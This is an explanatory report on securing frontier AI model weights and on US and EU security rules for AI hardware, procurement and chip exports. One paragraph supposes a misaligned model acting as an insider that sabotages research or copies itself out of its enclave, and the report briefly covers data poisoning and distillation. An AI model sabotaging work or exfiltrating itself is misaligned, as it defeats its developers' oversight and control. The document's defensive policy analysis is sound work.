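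*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (2024) notes that a limit on outgoing data works only if it covers every outgoing connection from every place that stores the weights. The draft does not set a number because the right one depends on the model's size and how much time the defenders need.

### How the layers cover for each other

| What the attacker has managed | What still stands in the way |
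|---|---|
| Taken over a host processor in the enclave | The accelerator denies the host access to its memory, and the outbound limit slows any copying |
| Broken one manufacturer's encryption device | The other manufacturer's device still encrypts the traffic |
| Recruited one employee | A second person has to approve operations on the weights |
| Hidden a radio transmitter in a server | The rack and the building block its signal |
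| Found a way to read an accelerator's memory by opening it | The attacker has to get past the guards and the chip's tamper protection |

None of these protections would be enough alone. The outbound limit cannot stop someone from carrying out a disk, and the design requires large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted physical media. Two employees who conspire can defeat the two-person rule. An isolated network does not keep out malicious hardware that arrives in a delivery, so the draft also requires acceptance tests.

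Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of getting past each of four independent layers, the chance of getting past all four is one in 10,000. But if one administrator's account can switch off all four, the attacker needs only that account. Strong layers on one route also don't stop an attacker who takes another, such as through a forgotten backup outside the enclave.

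Some valuable secrets are too small for a limit on outbound data to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to steal the ideas behind a model, and a spy could learn some of those ideas from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

A rival can also use distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers, without stealing the weights. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI said that Chinese companies were doing this to leading US models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that six companies were involved and lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as targets. Outsiders could not query a model on an isolated network, but they can still query the models a laboratory sells.

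### Gaps in the draft

No laboratory can build the whole design with the accelerators now on sale. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the host processor, and chip makers do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. Chip makers must add the missing features before they send a design to the foundry, so laboratories need to ask for them years in advance. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether suitable chips will arrive in time.

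Staff vetting may need government help. A company can ask employees to fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and it can interview their references, but it can use only sources legally open to private employers. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely it monitors staff. Only the company's own security officers would approve the secure rooms, and Thiergart and colleagues question the value of that approval.

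Detecting poisoned data is an unsolved problem. The design holds all outside data in a separate area until automatic screening clears it, and people review what the screening flags. But Thiergart and colleagues call the best available defences "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". They want laboratories to record which version of the detector checked each dataset so that the data can be rechecked when a better detector is available, though by then the model may already have learned from poisoned data.

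The draft also counts misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, as a kind of insider. Such a model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the enclave. This version contains no measures specific to this threat, on the grounds that defences against states largely overlap with defences against it. The argument is convincing for theft, since the outbound limit applies to whoever sends the data. It is weaker for sabotage, because background checks and two-person rules were made for people, and under the design the model would write and run research experiments.

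### Lost research speed against a stolen lead

The draft does not estimate the cost of these protections. Construction and special chips would add expense, but slower research may matter more to a laboratory in a race. Engineers would have to wait for tests and signatures before running code on the weights, and fewer of them would have access. Training one model across several sites might become impossible because the sites could not exchange updates quickly enough. Thiergart and colleagues suggest daily deliveries of encrypted disks as a speculative solution. In RAND's interviews, the measures that would most affect productivity and collaboration were the most controversial.

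The benefit of combining these protections is keeping the model out of a rival's hands. Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that the theft of an automated researcher would erase the American lead just when laboratories needed time for safety work.

Suppose a laboratory is six months ahead and has a 50% chance of having its weights stolen, which would erase its lead. Its expected lead is three months. If SL5 cut the chance of theft to 10% but delayed research by a month, the expected lead would be 0.9 × 5, or 4.5 months. SL5 would be worth having for any delay shorter than about 2.7 months. Nobody knows the real odds, and a rival could also catch up through distillation or stolen ideas, which would make protecting the weights less valuable. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model.

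Preparing now and switching on the strictest rules later would postpone much of the slowdown those rules cause. This is a reasonable compromise for buildings and chips, which take years to build. But a state may already be inside the laboratory's ordinary network when the rules take effect, since RAND reports that most advanced, long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years.

The government could share the cost. In an essay for IFP, a US think tank, members of the RAND team proposed a national effort to reach SL5.

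### Where the leading laboratories stand

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report of 4 December, in which two people familiar with the matter said both companies were at or just below SL3. Anthropic disputed this description of the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report.

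Outside assessments can easily miss protections that a company keeps secret, but Anthropic's own account supports the main point. According to Faisal, the company said in an August risk report that sophisticated insiders and state attackers using chains of unknown flaws were "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no leading developer could stop them and that it was investing heavily to change this.

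Anthropic already limits outbound data, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). Anthropic and OpenAI are also working on insider threats. According to Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026), Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles and expects more job applicants with false identities. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices. It told the *Financial Times* that it treats protecting its technology, data and people as a matter of national importance.

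The public evidence about OpenAI's level is weaker because it comes mostly from the two anonymous sources. Harjas reports that the security start-up Hacktron broke into the company in July by taking over two employees' accounts. This does not show that Hacktron could have reached the weights, but a start-up has far fewer resources than the attacker in the SL5 draft. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says current best practice falls short of SL5, and predicts that on the present course laboratories will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

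## Security requirements in government purchasing and product law

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much security to build. A government can override that choice by writing requirements into its contracts with suppliers, or by setting conditions that every maker must meet before selling a product. The United States relies mainly on contracts, and the European Union on conditions of sale.

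### How a contract clause reaches one supplier

Suppose a company with 200 employees builds custom AI servers for a US military laboratory. The laboratory gives the company technical drawings that are not classified but still need protection. Officials call this kind of material controlled unclassified information.

A clause in defense contracts, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires a contractor to protect sensitive technical drawings and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. In another clause, the contracting officer fills in the level the company must reach under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), according to the Federal Register (2025). At Level 2, the company must meet 110 requirements from NIST SP 800-171. One of these is multi-factor login, so an engineer who used to open the drawings with only a password now also needs a physical key or a code.

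The company's evidence is a written security plan and a score. The score starts at 110 and drops by one, three or five points for each requirement the company does not meet. A company that lacks multi-factor login, a five-point requirement, and has four one-point gaps scores 101. The Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, lets a company fix some gaps within 180 days of its assessment if it scores at least 88. Nearly all of those gaps must be worth one point, and the company in this example cannot postpone adding multi-factor login because it is worth five.

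For now, a company assesses itself every three years, and a senior official affirms each year that the company still complies.

A company without the required CMMC level can't win the contract, but falsely affirming compliance may cost it more. *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Reckless disregard for the truth is enough to make a company liable, even if it didn't lie deliberately. Employees who expose the falsehood can receive a share of the money recovered.

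These requirements protect the drawings on the company's computers, not the servers it delivers. The company could score 110 and still ship a server with a vulnerable BMC. The CMMC clause does not apply to contracts solely for off-the-shelf products, so a laboratory ordering a standard AI server from a catalogue would not use the clause.

### The suspended audits

From 10 November 2026, the second phase was due to require companies that handle this kind of information to get an outside audit before winning a contract. The Pentagon suspended that phase on 13 July. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) argues that the cost of compliance was driving innovative companies out of the defence industry.

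There were also too few assessors. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*, reports that more than 100,000 companies needed an audit and roughly 100 accredited assessors could provide one. With each company audited every three years, each assessor would have had to complete more than one audit every working day. GAO, Congress's audit office, had already warned in March in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) that outside factors could impede the programme.

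The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses when it asked for comments, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Many responses came from contractors who would have had to pay for the audits, so this support is weak evidence that the audits were a bad idea. Arrington, a former Pentagon information chief, argued against loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026). So did The Cyber AB (2026), which accredits the assessors and has an interest in keeping the audits. By late October, the Pentagon's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

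The 110 requirements still apply, and the Pentagon still conducts some assessments itself. Fuentes and colleagues believe individual programmes may still demand an outside audit, but the department's website describes only self-assessments. They also think the pause increases a company's legal risk, because an executive must now sign without an independent record to rely on.

Other agencies may soon impose similar requirements. In June 2026, the council that writes federal purchasing rules updated a proposal that would extend protections derived from SP 800-171 to controlled information under all federal contracts.

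### Cloud services and FedRAMP

If the example company also rents accelerators to US agencies as a cloud service, it needs FedRAMP approval. On the traditional route, an accredited outside assessor tests the service against controls from NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue that the draft SL5 standard extends. An agency then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and other agencies can reuse the assessment. The provider must keep scanning for vulnerabilities and reporting the results. In 2025 FedRAMP began testing a faster route, 20x, which relies more on automated checks and less on written descriptions.

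FedRAMP covers the server itself more directly than CMMC does. Its SI-7 control requires tools that detect unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information, but the catalogue lets each organisation choose which software and firmware the tools must cover. If a provider lists the main start-up firmware but not the BMC's, the assessor or the agency has to notice the omission.

### Bans on named suppliers and chips

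Section 889 of the US National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019 restricts suppliers rather than setting security controls. Since August 2019 it has barred federal agencies from buying certain telecommunications and video equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies. Since August 2020 it has also barred them from contracting with companies that use such equipment as an important part of any system, even for unrelated work. A company that sells servers to an agency could therefore lose its contract because a branch office uses a Huawei router.

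Section 5949 of the 2023 defence act applies a similar idea to chips. The Chinese companies it names are the chip manufacturer SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). In February 2026, the government proposed a rule for applying the ban, which takes effect on 23 December 2027.

Contractors have to check the flash memory in an AI server's solid-state drives and the small chips that regulate power, which may reach them through several distributors. The accelerators are easier to check because they usually come from TSMC. Wilson Sonsini's *Proposed FAR Rule on Semiconductors* notes that contractors will have to review their supply chains. They may also have to redesign products to replace banned chips, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases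 of Certain Semiconductor Products*. A hardware bill of materials would make banned chips easier to find.

National Law Review's *Decoupling Chinese Chips* explains that contractors had been unsure since 2022 whether the chip ban would cover equipment they use themselves, as Section 889 does. The ban is worded to cover what agencies obtain, so it should not apply to a supplier's own office computers. Agencies do not have to remove banned chips from equipment they already own and can keep buying spare parts for it, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026). A server bought in November 2027 could therefore still contain these chips years later.

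The case for such bans is that a buyer can find out who made a chip much more easily than whether it contains a hidden circuit. But a maker's name is a crude measure of risk, since a ban does nothing about a careless supplier in a friendly country. Bans also depend on political decisions that can change quickly. On 13 February 2026, the Pentagon posted a new version of a separate list of Chinese companies, with YMTC and CXMT removed, then withdrew it within hours without a public explanation (DLA Piper (2026)). Section 5949 itself names both companies, so removing them from the Pentagon's list would not have lifted the chip ban.

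### Software attestation: from one form to agency choice

In purchasing rules, software attestation means a declaration signed by a company officer, not a report signed by a security chip.

In September 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to obtain declarations from software producers that they followed certain security practices. CISA later wrote a common form for these declarations, which covered practices such as protecting the systems that build the software. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* explains that the government wanted a standard way to assess suppliers after the SolarWinds attack.

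The budget office ended that requirement on 23 January 2026 with a new memo, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. In it, Vought (2026) called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and said it had neglected insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and write assurance policies that match their risks. They may keep using the common form. They may also write contracts that entitle them to a current software bill of materials on request, which for a cloud service should cover the software actually running. The memo also refers them to a CISA guide on hardware bills of materials.

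A common form lets a company answer the same questions once for every agency, and it gives a small agency without its own experts a minimum standard. Its weakness is that it mostly recorded a promise. A company could sign it honestly and still overlook an old key, as LiteLLM did.

Letting agencies decide what to require makes more sense for AI servers, because the old form did not cover chips or other hardware. An agency that buys these servers can now ask for signed firmware, a parts list and proof of recovery. But it can also ask for very little, so the new policy is better for agencies with strong security teams and probably worse for the rest. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes a move away from a single government-wide approach. If each agency writes its own questionnaire, suppliers will do more paperwork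 than before.

### AI security in the 2026 defence act

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Its most important AI provision for suppliers is Section 1513, which requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI systems it acquires and then make contractors follow it. The section, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host these systems. It covers source code, training data and model weights, and the risks it lists include counterfeit parts, data poisoning, tampering, theft and insider threats.

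The most capable AI systems take priority, and the strictest requirements for them must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the government networks used for intelligence and military command. That would be much stricter than CMMC Level 2. But the Pentagon must weigh the benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development, which gives suppliers a legal basis for arguing against expensive measures.

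Congress set no deadline for the framework, only for a progress update, which was due within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. *Binders won’t stop bullets*, an opinion piece published in the Washington Examiner in July, points out that this date had passed. Section 1513 also requires the Pentagon to build on existing frameworks such as CMMC, whose outside audits the Pentagon has since suspended. Unless the new framework has its own assessors, an AI company might be the only one checking its claim to protect its weights to a very high standard. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) describes the provision as an important first.

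Other sections have clearer dates or narrower aims:

| Section | What it requires | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | A Pentagon-wide policy on AI security, including tampered models and model files that run code | Mid-June 2026, with a report to Congress by 31 August |
| 1532 | No use of AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, or companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with some exceptions | |
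| 1533 | A team to assess AI models, then a framework for testing and buying them | June 2026 for the team, June 2027 for the framework |
| 6601 | NSA guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by states | |

The details of Section 1512 come from AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), and the dates for Section 1533 come from WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The other two appear in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

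These rules apply only to companies that want government business. They do not cover a laboratory that buys 100,000 accelerators for its own use and sells nothing to the government.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to "products with digital elements", which broadly means hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers that sell these products in the EU must meet the Act's security requirements, whoever the customer is.

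Many of these requirements match the secure-by-design principles. A product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, have secure default settings, and protect its code and data from unauthorised changes. The maker must draw up a software bill of materials and normally provide security updates for at least five years, which is about as long as a heavily used accelerator lasts. It must also check the components it buys from others and report any flaw it finds in them to whoever maintains them. For the most serious breaches, authorities can fine the maker up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

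The assessor depends on the product. Most makers can assess themselves. Products that the law calls "important" face stricter rules, and some need an outside assessor. For AI infrastructure, the coverage looks roughly like this:

| Product or service | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| AI server sold in the EU | Yes, including its firmware |
| Accelerator or firmware sold separately | Yes |
| Operating system, boot manager, or processor with security functions | Yes, as an important product. Self-assessment is possible if the maker fully follows approved standards |
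| Hypervisor or container runtime | Yes, and it normally needs an outside assessor |
| Cloud processing that an AI app needs to work, designed by the app's maker | Yes, as part of the app |
| AI service used only through a website | Generally no. EU rules for important services may cover the provider instead |
| Accelerator that a cloud company designs and keeps for its own use | Probably not, since nobody sells it |
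| Model weights offered for download | Unclear, because the law defines software as computer code |

The Act therefore only partly covers the largest AI services. It directly protects a hospital that buys a server, but a hospital that rents the same server from a cloud company depends on what that company required of its supplier.

### Reporting duties since September 2026

Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required makers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect their products' security. Companies had previously shared such information mostly by choice, according to *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026). The duty also covers products put on sale before the Act's main requirements take effect.

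No attacks using the October 2026 flaw in UEFI firmware were known in early December, so makers did not yet have to report it as an exploited flaw. If a server maker got reliable evidence of an attack at 9 a.m. on a Monday, it would owe an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday, under the 24-hour and 72-hour limits listed in itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). A final report would be due 14 days after a fix became available. Every maker that learned of the attack would have to report it if its own products had the same flaw, and authorities could see from these reports how widely the shared code had spread.

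The manufacturer sends one report to its national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time, according to ComplexDiscovery. It uses an online platform that ENISA runs, and cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026) confirms that the platform opened on time. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) states that organisations supporting open-source projects must also report, to the extent that they take part in development. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page indicates that their duty starts later than the manufacturers'.

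Early reports can help authorities warn operators before an attack spreads, but they also put details of unfixed flaws in one place, which would be very useful to a spy. The European Commission says a national team can delay passing a report to other countries in exceptional cases. This limits how many people see the report, but the reporting platform still needs strong protection.

### The AI Act's security duties

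Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity and to resist attempts to alter their behaviour or outputs. Where appropriate, their makers must also take measures against poisoned data, poisoned models, deceptive inputs and attacks that extract confidential information.

Article 15, like the logging rules, has been postponed and will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the use. A high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements generally counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirement. The hospital's diagnostic model would probably not benefit, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices. Until August 2028, its maker would mainly have to follow the more general security rules in medical-device law.

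Article 55 matters more for AI data centres because it requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide "adequate" cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. The duty covers developers that US purchasing rules may not cover, but "adequate" could mean any level from RAND's SL2 to SL4.

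### The British code and the ETSI standard

In January 2025 the UK published the voluntary code of practice on which ETSI's EN 304 223 is based. The code divides responsibility among developers, operators and the people who control the data. Under the code, all three should keep an inventory of their AI assets, secure their supply chain, and dispose of old models and data safely. Developers should also publish hashes of the model components they share, so that recipients can check the components. Most of this is sound but general, and an operator could follow the code without using measured boot or a tamper-evident log.

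Following EN 304 223 is voluntary and does not by itself prove compliance with the EU AI Act. Any hospital or ministry could make the standard binding on a supplier by requiring it in a contract, but would then have to decide what evidence to accept and who should check it.

### What the voluntary pledge achieved

CISA launched its secure-by-design pledge in May 2024 with 68 companies. The companies promised to work towards seven goals within a year, including wider use of multi-factor authentication, fewer default passwords and fewer vulnerabilities of at least one common type.

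Some companies that signed the pledge reported progress, but each could choose its own measures. If one company counts administrators who use multi-factor login and another counts all customers who use it, their percentages cannot be combined or compared. Companies that were already improving were probably also more likely to sign. The results therefore do not show how much the pledge changed.

The pledge also focused on business software and cloud services, and physical products were outside its main scope. Even if it had fully succeeded, most of an AI server's hardware would have been unaffected.

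### False claims and failed audits

Enforcement cases show what can happen when companies assess themselves. Fuentes and colleagues mention a $4.6 million settlement over inflated scores. The contractor, MORSECORP, reported a score of 104 out of 110 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company its real score was −142, which is possible because deductions can exceed 110 points. MORSECORP did not correct the reported score until June 2023, after it received a subpoena.

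An organisation that manages research contracts for the Georgia Institute of Technology reached an $875,000 settlement with the Justice Department. The department alleged that a laboratory doing sensitive defence research had gone without required anti-virus software, and that the organisation had submitted a security score for a nonexistent computer system. Two former members of the university's cybersecurity team started the case.

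A third case is closer to secure by design because it concerned a product. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle claims that it had sold agencies machines with software vulnerabilities and without adequate security in their design. The Justice Department did not have to show that anyone had broken into a machine. A maker of AI servers that promised signed firmware and did not deliver it could face a similar claim. Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* predicts that the pattern of defence cyber-fraud cases will repeat in the market for military AI.

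The three settlements total about $15.3 million, or 0.2% of the $6.8 billion that Fuentes and colleagues report for all False Claims Act settlements and judgments in fiscal year 2025. They are a small and unusual sample, because a case normally needs an insider or investigator who knows that a claim is false. They prove that some self-assessments were badly wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

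A 2019 audit by the Pentagon's inspector general found that a small group of contractors did not consistently use required protections such as multi-factor login and strong passwords. The problem may be continuing. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, reports on two surveys of defence contractors by Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which both sell help with compliance and so benefit from finding a gap.

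This evidence supports outside checks over self-assessment. It does not show that audited companies suffer fewer break-ins, which would require comparing similar companies with and without audits over several years.

### Paperwork and small companies

Critics of these rules argue that they produce documents instead of security. MORSECORP's case supports this criticism, since the company had a document showing a score of 104 when its true score was −142. But an independent review revealed the true score, so requiring the document without the review would be a poor solution.

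Buyers of AI servers can often ask for evidence that the servers themselves produce. The contract could require each server to pass attestation with a current firmware version and match its signed parts list before the buyer pays. The buyer's computer can check both at delivery and repeat the attestation daily. These checks would test the product directly and cost a small supplier little if the chips already support them. They would not replace audits of staff, buildings or the supplier's network. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, also wants CMMC to rely less on assessments made at a single point in time.

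The objection that such rules favour large companies is stronger. Fuentes and colleagues cite Pentagon estimates of about $105,000 for an outside audit. Meeting the underlying requirements costs another $148,200 in the first year for a small company and $543,400 for a larger one. Together, the audit and requirements would take about 5% of revenue for a small company with $5 million in revenue, compared with about 0.13% for a company with $500 million.

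The US Small Business Administration has cited costs approaching $600,000 for an individual company, but this is probably an extreme case. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) gives an estimate of over $7 billion for small businesses, which averages about $70,000 each if it covers 100,000 of them.

Suspending the audits saves the small company at most $105,000 of its $253,200 first-year bill, or 41%. The rest pays for protections its contract already required. If the government wants to keep small suppliers without accepting weaker security, it could pay for their audits, or provide a secure network where they can work on protected drawings. Limiting audits to suppliers with the most sensitive information would also reduce the shortage of assessors.

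The EU's Cyber Resilience Act lets small companies use simplified technical documentation, and authorities cannot fine them for missing the 24-hour deadline for an early warning. These companies must still build secure products and provide updates. A maker with few staff may find five years of firmware updates harder to manage than the initial paperwork, especially if it depends on a larger company to fix the code first.

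## Security conditions in export rules

Purchasing rules bind a government's own suppliers, and the Cyber Resilience Act binds makers that sell in the EU. The United States can also influence security at a data centre in Saudi Arabia, because the most advanced accelerators depend on American technology and exporters need permission to ship them to many countries.

That permission is a licence from BIS, which can refuse one unless the exporter or the buyer meets security conditions. BIS's parent agency, the Commerce Department, can also promote approved packages of American AI abroad and help them find finance. Companies can sell abroad without this support, but not without a required licence.

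### Conditions on a licence

In October 2024 BIS created an authorisation for whole data centres. The operator applied once, and after approval American companies could ship it accelerators without a separate licence for each order.

The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 went much further. It limited how many advanced chips most countries could import, and let trusted cloud companies exceed those limits if they met strict security standards, including the controls that FedRAMP requires for its most sensitive services. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule would have burdened companies and treated dozens of friendly countries as second-tier.

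Since then, the administration has mostly set conditions deal by deal. In November 2025 it approved sales to G42, in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, of the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips each. In January 2026 BIS also relaxed its licensing policy for selling China chips up to roughly the level of NVIDIA's H200, moving from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case decisions. That was still the policy in early December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

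| Measure | Who must prove what | How officials check |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre authorisation, 2024 | The operator describes its physical and network security, its supply chain and its customers | Several departments review the application, and US officials can inspect the site |
| Diffusion rule, 2025 (withdrawn) | The cloud company meets named security standards and limits on where it puts its chips | Application and regular reports |
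| Gulf approvals, 2025 | The buyers meet "rigorous" security and reporting requirements | BIS oversees compliance, but the announcement gave no detailed terms |
| H200 rule for China, 2026 | The exporter shows that US customers have enough supply, and that the buyer screens its own customers and prevents unauthorised remote use | BIS reviews the application, and an independent US laboratory tests the chip's performance |

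The H200 rule also limits volume. For any given chip, the total computing power sold to China may be at most half the total sold to US customers. If US customers bought a million H200s, China could receive at most 500,000.

These conditions concern who uses the chips much more than how well anyone has secured them. The laboratory test can show that an exporter isn't shipping a faster chip as an H200, but it doesn't examine the server's BMC. The rule also doesn't require measured boot or tamper-evident logs. Customer screening is hard to verify because BIS needs the Chinese government's cooperation to visit a site in China.

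The Gulf terms may be stricter, but outsiders cannot tell because US law generally keeps licence applications confidential. This protects commercial secrets, but it also prevents security researchers from pointing out gaps in the conditions and future buyers from preparing to meet them.

### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump established the American AI Exports Program by executive order on 23 July 2025, the day the White House published its AI Action Plan. The order promotes "full-stack" packages, covering everything from chips to applications. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) invited groups of companies to apply between 1 April and 30 June 2026. Each package had to include hardware, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications.

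Commerce can help an approved package by lobbying foreign governments, referring it to federal lenders and prioritising its export licences. The package still needs those licences, so BIS's conditions continue to apply.

Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) lists four grounds for the decision: compliance with the programme's rules; potential to advance the order's goals; how the package handles national-security risks, including cybersecurity; and whether its "cybersecurity architecture" aligns with standards. The last two concern security and, as the law firm describes them, set no minimum. A group could offer signed firmware, attestation and outside audits, or a much thinner plan, and officials would have to judge whether it was good enough.

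The rule on American content is far more precise. The law firm Cassidy Levy Kent says a package presumptively meets it if at least 51% of the hardware's value is of US origin. Pillsbury, another law firm, says each proposal must demonstrate the 51%, with case-by-case exceptions for some foreign companies. The difference matters because a group at 48% could still argue its case under a presumption.

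A package with $60 million of accelerators made entirely in Asia and $40 million of other hardware made entirely in the United States has an American share of 40%. It would not meet the required share even if every device in it were well protected, while a package of American-made servers with an unpatched BMC could meet it. Buying from domestic factories may reduce the risk of foreign tampering, but it is a poor substitute for testing the product.

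Companies had submitted 78 applications by the deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). When the agency published that figure on 6 July, the Secretary of Commerce had not yet issued final decisions. Pillsbury reports that Commerce intended to check each application for completeness within 14 days and decide within 60. The number of applications shows that American sellers want government help, but it is weak evidence of foreign demand because letters of intent from buyers were optional.

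Alvarez & Marsal's *American AI Exports Program* (2026) shows what detailed demands might look like. The consultancy proposed security controls at every layer based on NIST standards, continuous monitoring, location checks, and an independent American firm to verify all of these. Operators would also have to screen users and block prohibited topics. Alvarez & Marsal offers to be the verifier, so it would profit from its own proposal.

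Most of the technical controls are sensible, but blocking certain topics could conflict with confidential computing because someone would have to review what customers ask. A foreign ministry may not want an American contractor to oversee that review.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would require sellers exporting AI data-centre chips to have a reliable way to verify whether anyone had illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern". These destinations include China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement would cover exports to all foreign countries, including those for which exporters need no licence.

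Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version in June 2026 as an amendment to the House defence bill. The text, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), lets the Secretary of Commerce choose among several mechanisms:

- Regular inspections or inventories at the buyer's site.
- Regular written statements that every chip is accounted for, from an American company that keeps control of the chips or from another organisation the Secretary considers reliable.
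- Timed pings from a trusted landmark server.
- Any other method that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies. An American cloud company running its own data centre in Malaysia might only need to sign a statement, while a nearby Malaysian competitor has to accept pings or inspections. The difference makes sense if the American company is less likely to divert chips, but the competitor will probably see it as a trade advantage.

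Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections need only be "periodic". An owner who knows the date can bring in borrowed chips or replicas, as the defendants in the March 2026 smuggling case allegedly did. Rehman has no legal training but reads the text correctly. Commerce could fix this in its regulations by requiring surprise inspections and having inspectors make each chip sign a random number.

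Earlier versions focused more on location. The August 2025 text required a mechanism that "permits location verification" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The June 2026 version requires only a way to detect illegal diversion, so a company might comply without any automatic location check. Congress also loosened the timetable. The first two columns below follow Rehman's comparison.

| Requirement | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
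|---|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanisms on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| Duty to report suspected diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year | Commerce may include one in its rule |
| First study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if the study supports them | Mandatory | Optional | Optional |

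The change to reporting may matter most, because under the June version Commerce could drop the requirement to tell BIS when a chip stops responding. Commerce could also decide whether to keep a record of each chip's location and user.

If the president signed the June version on 20 December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress on possible mechanisms by 18 July 2027 and propose regulations by 16 September. The final rule would be due on 20 December 2027. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until the end of 2030, or at all.

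The longer timetable gives Commerce time to consult chip makers and estimate costs, which is reasonable for a requirement that covers every exported AI chip. But a year seems generous for the basic mechanisms, because they have to use techniques that are already feasible when the act becomes law, and NVIDIA already requires some overseas customers to run its location tool.

The Secretary could waive the requirements only if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, they conflicted with national security, and other export powers had failed to deal with competing foreign chips. The Secretary would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification, so the waiver would be hard to use merely because a chip maker complained about costs.

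### Status on 9 December 2026

The House passed its own defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats opposed it because of the war in Iran, so the narrow margin is a poor measure of support for chip controls.

On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiated between the two chambers. The text takes language from the Chip Security Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026), though details may differ from Huizenga's June version. On 9 December the bill was due before the House Rules Committee, and both chambers still had to hold their final votes.

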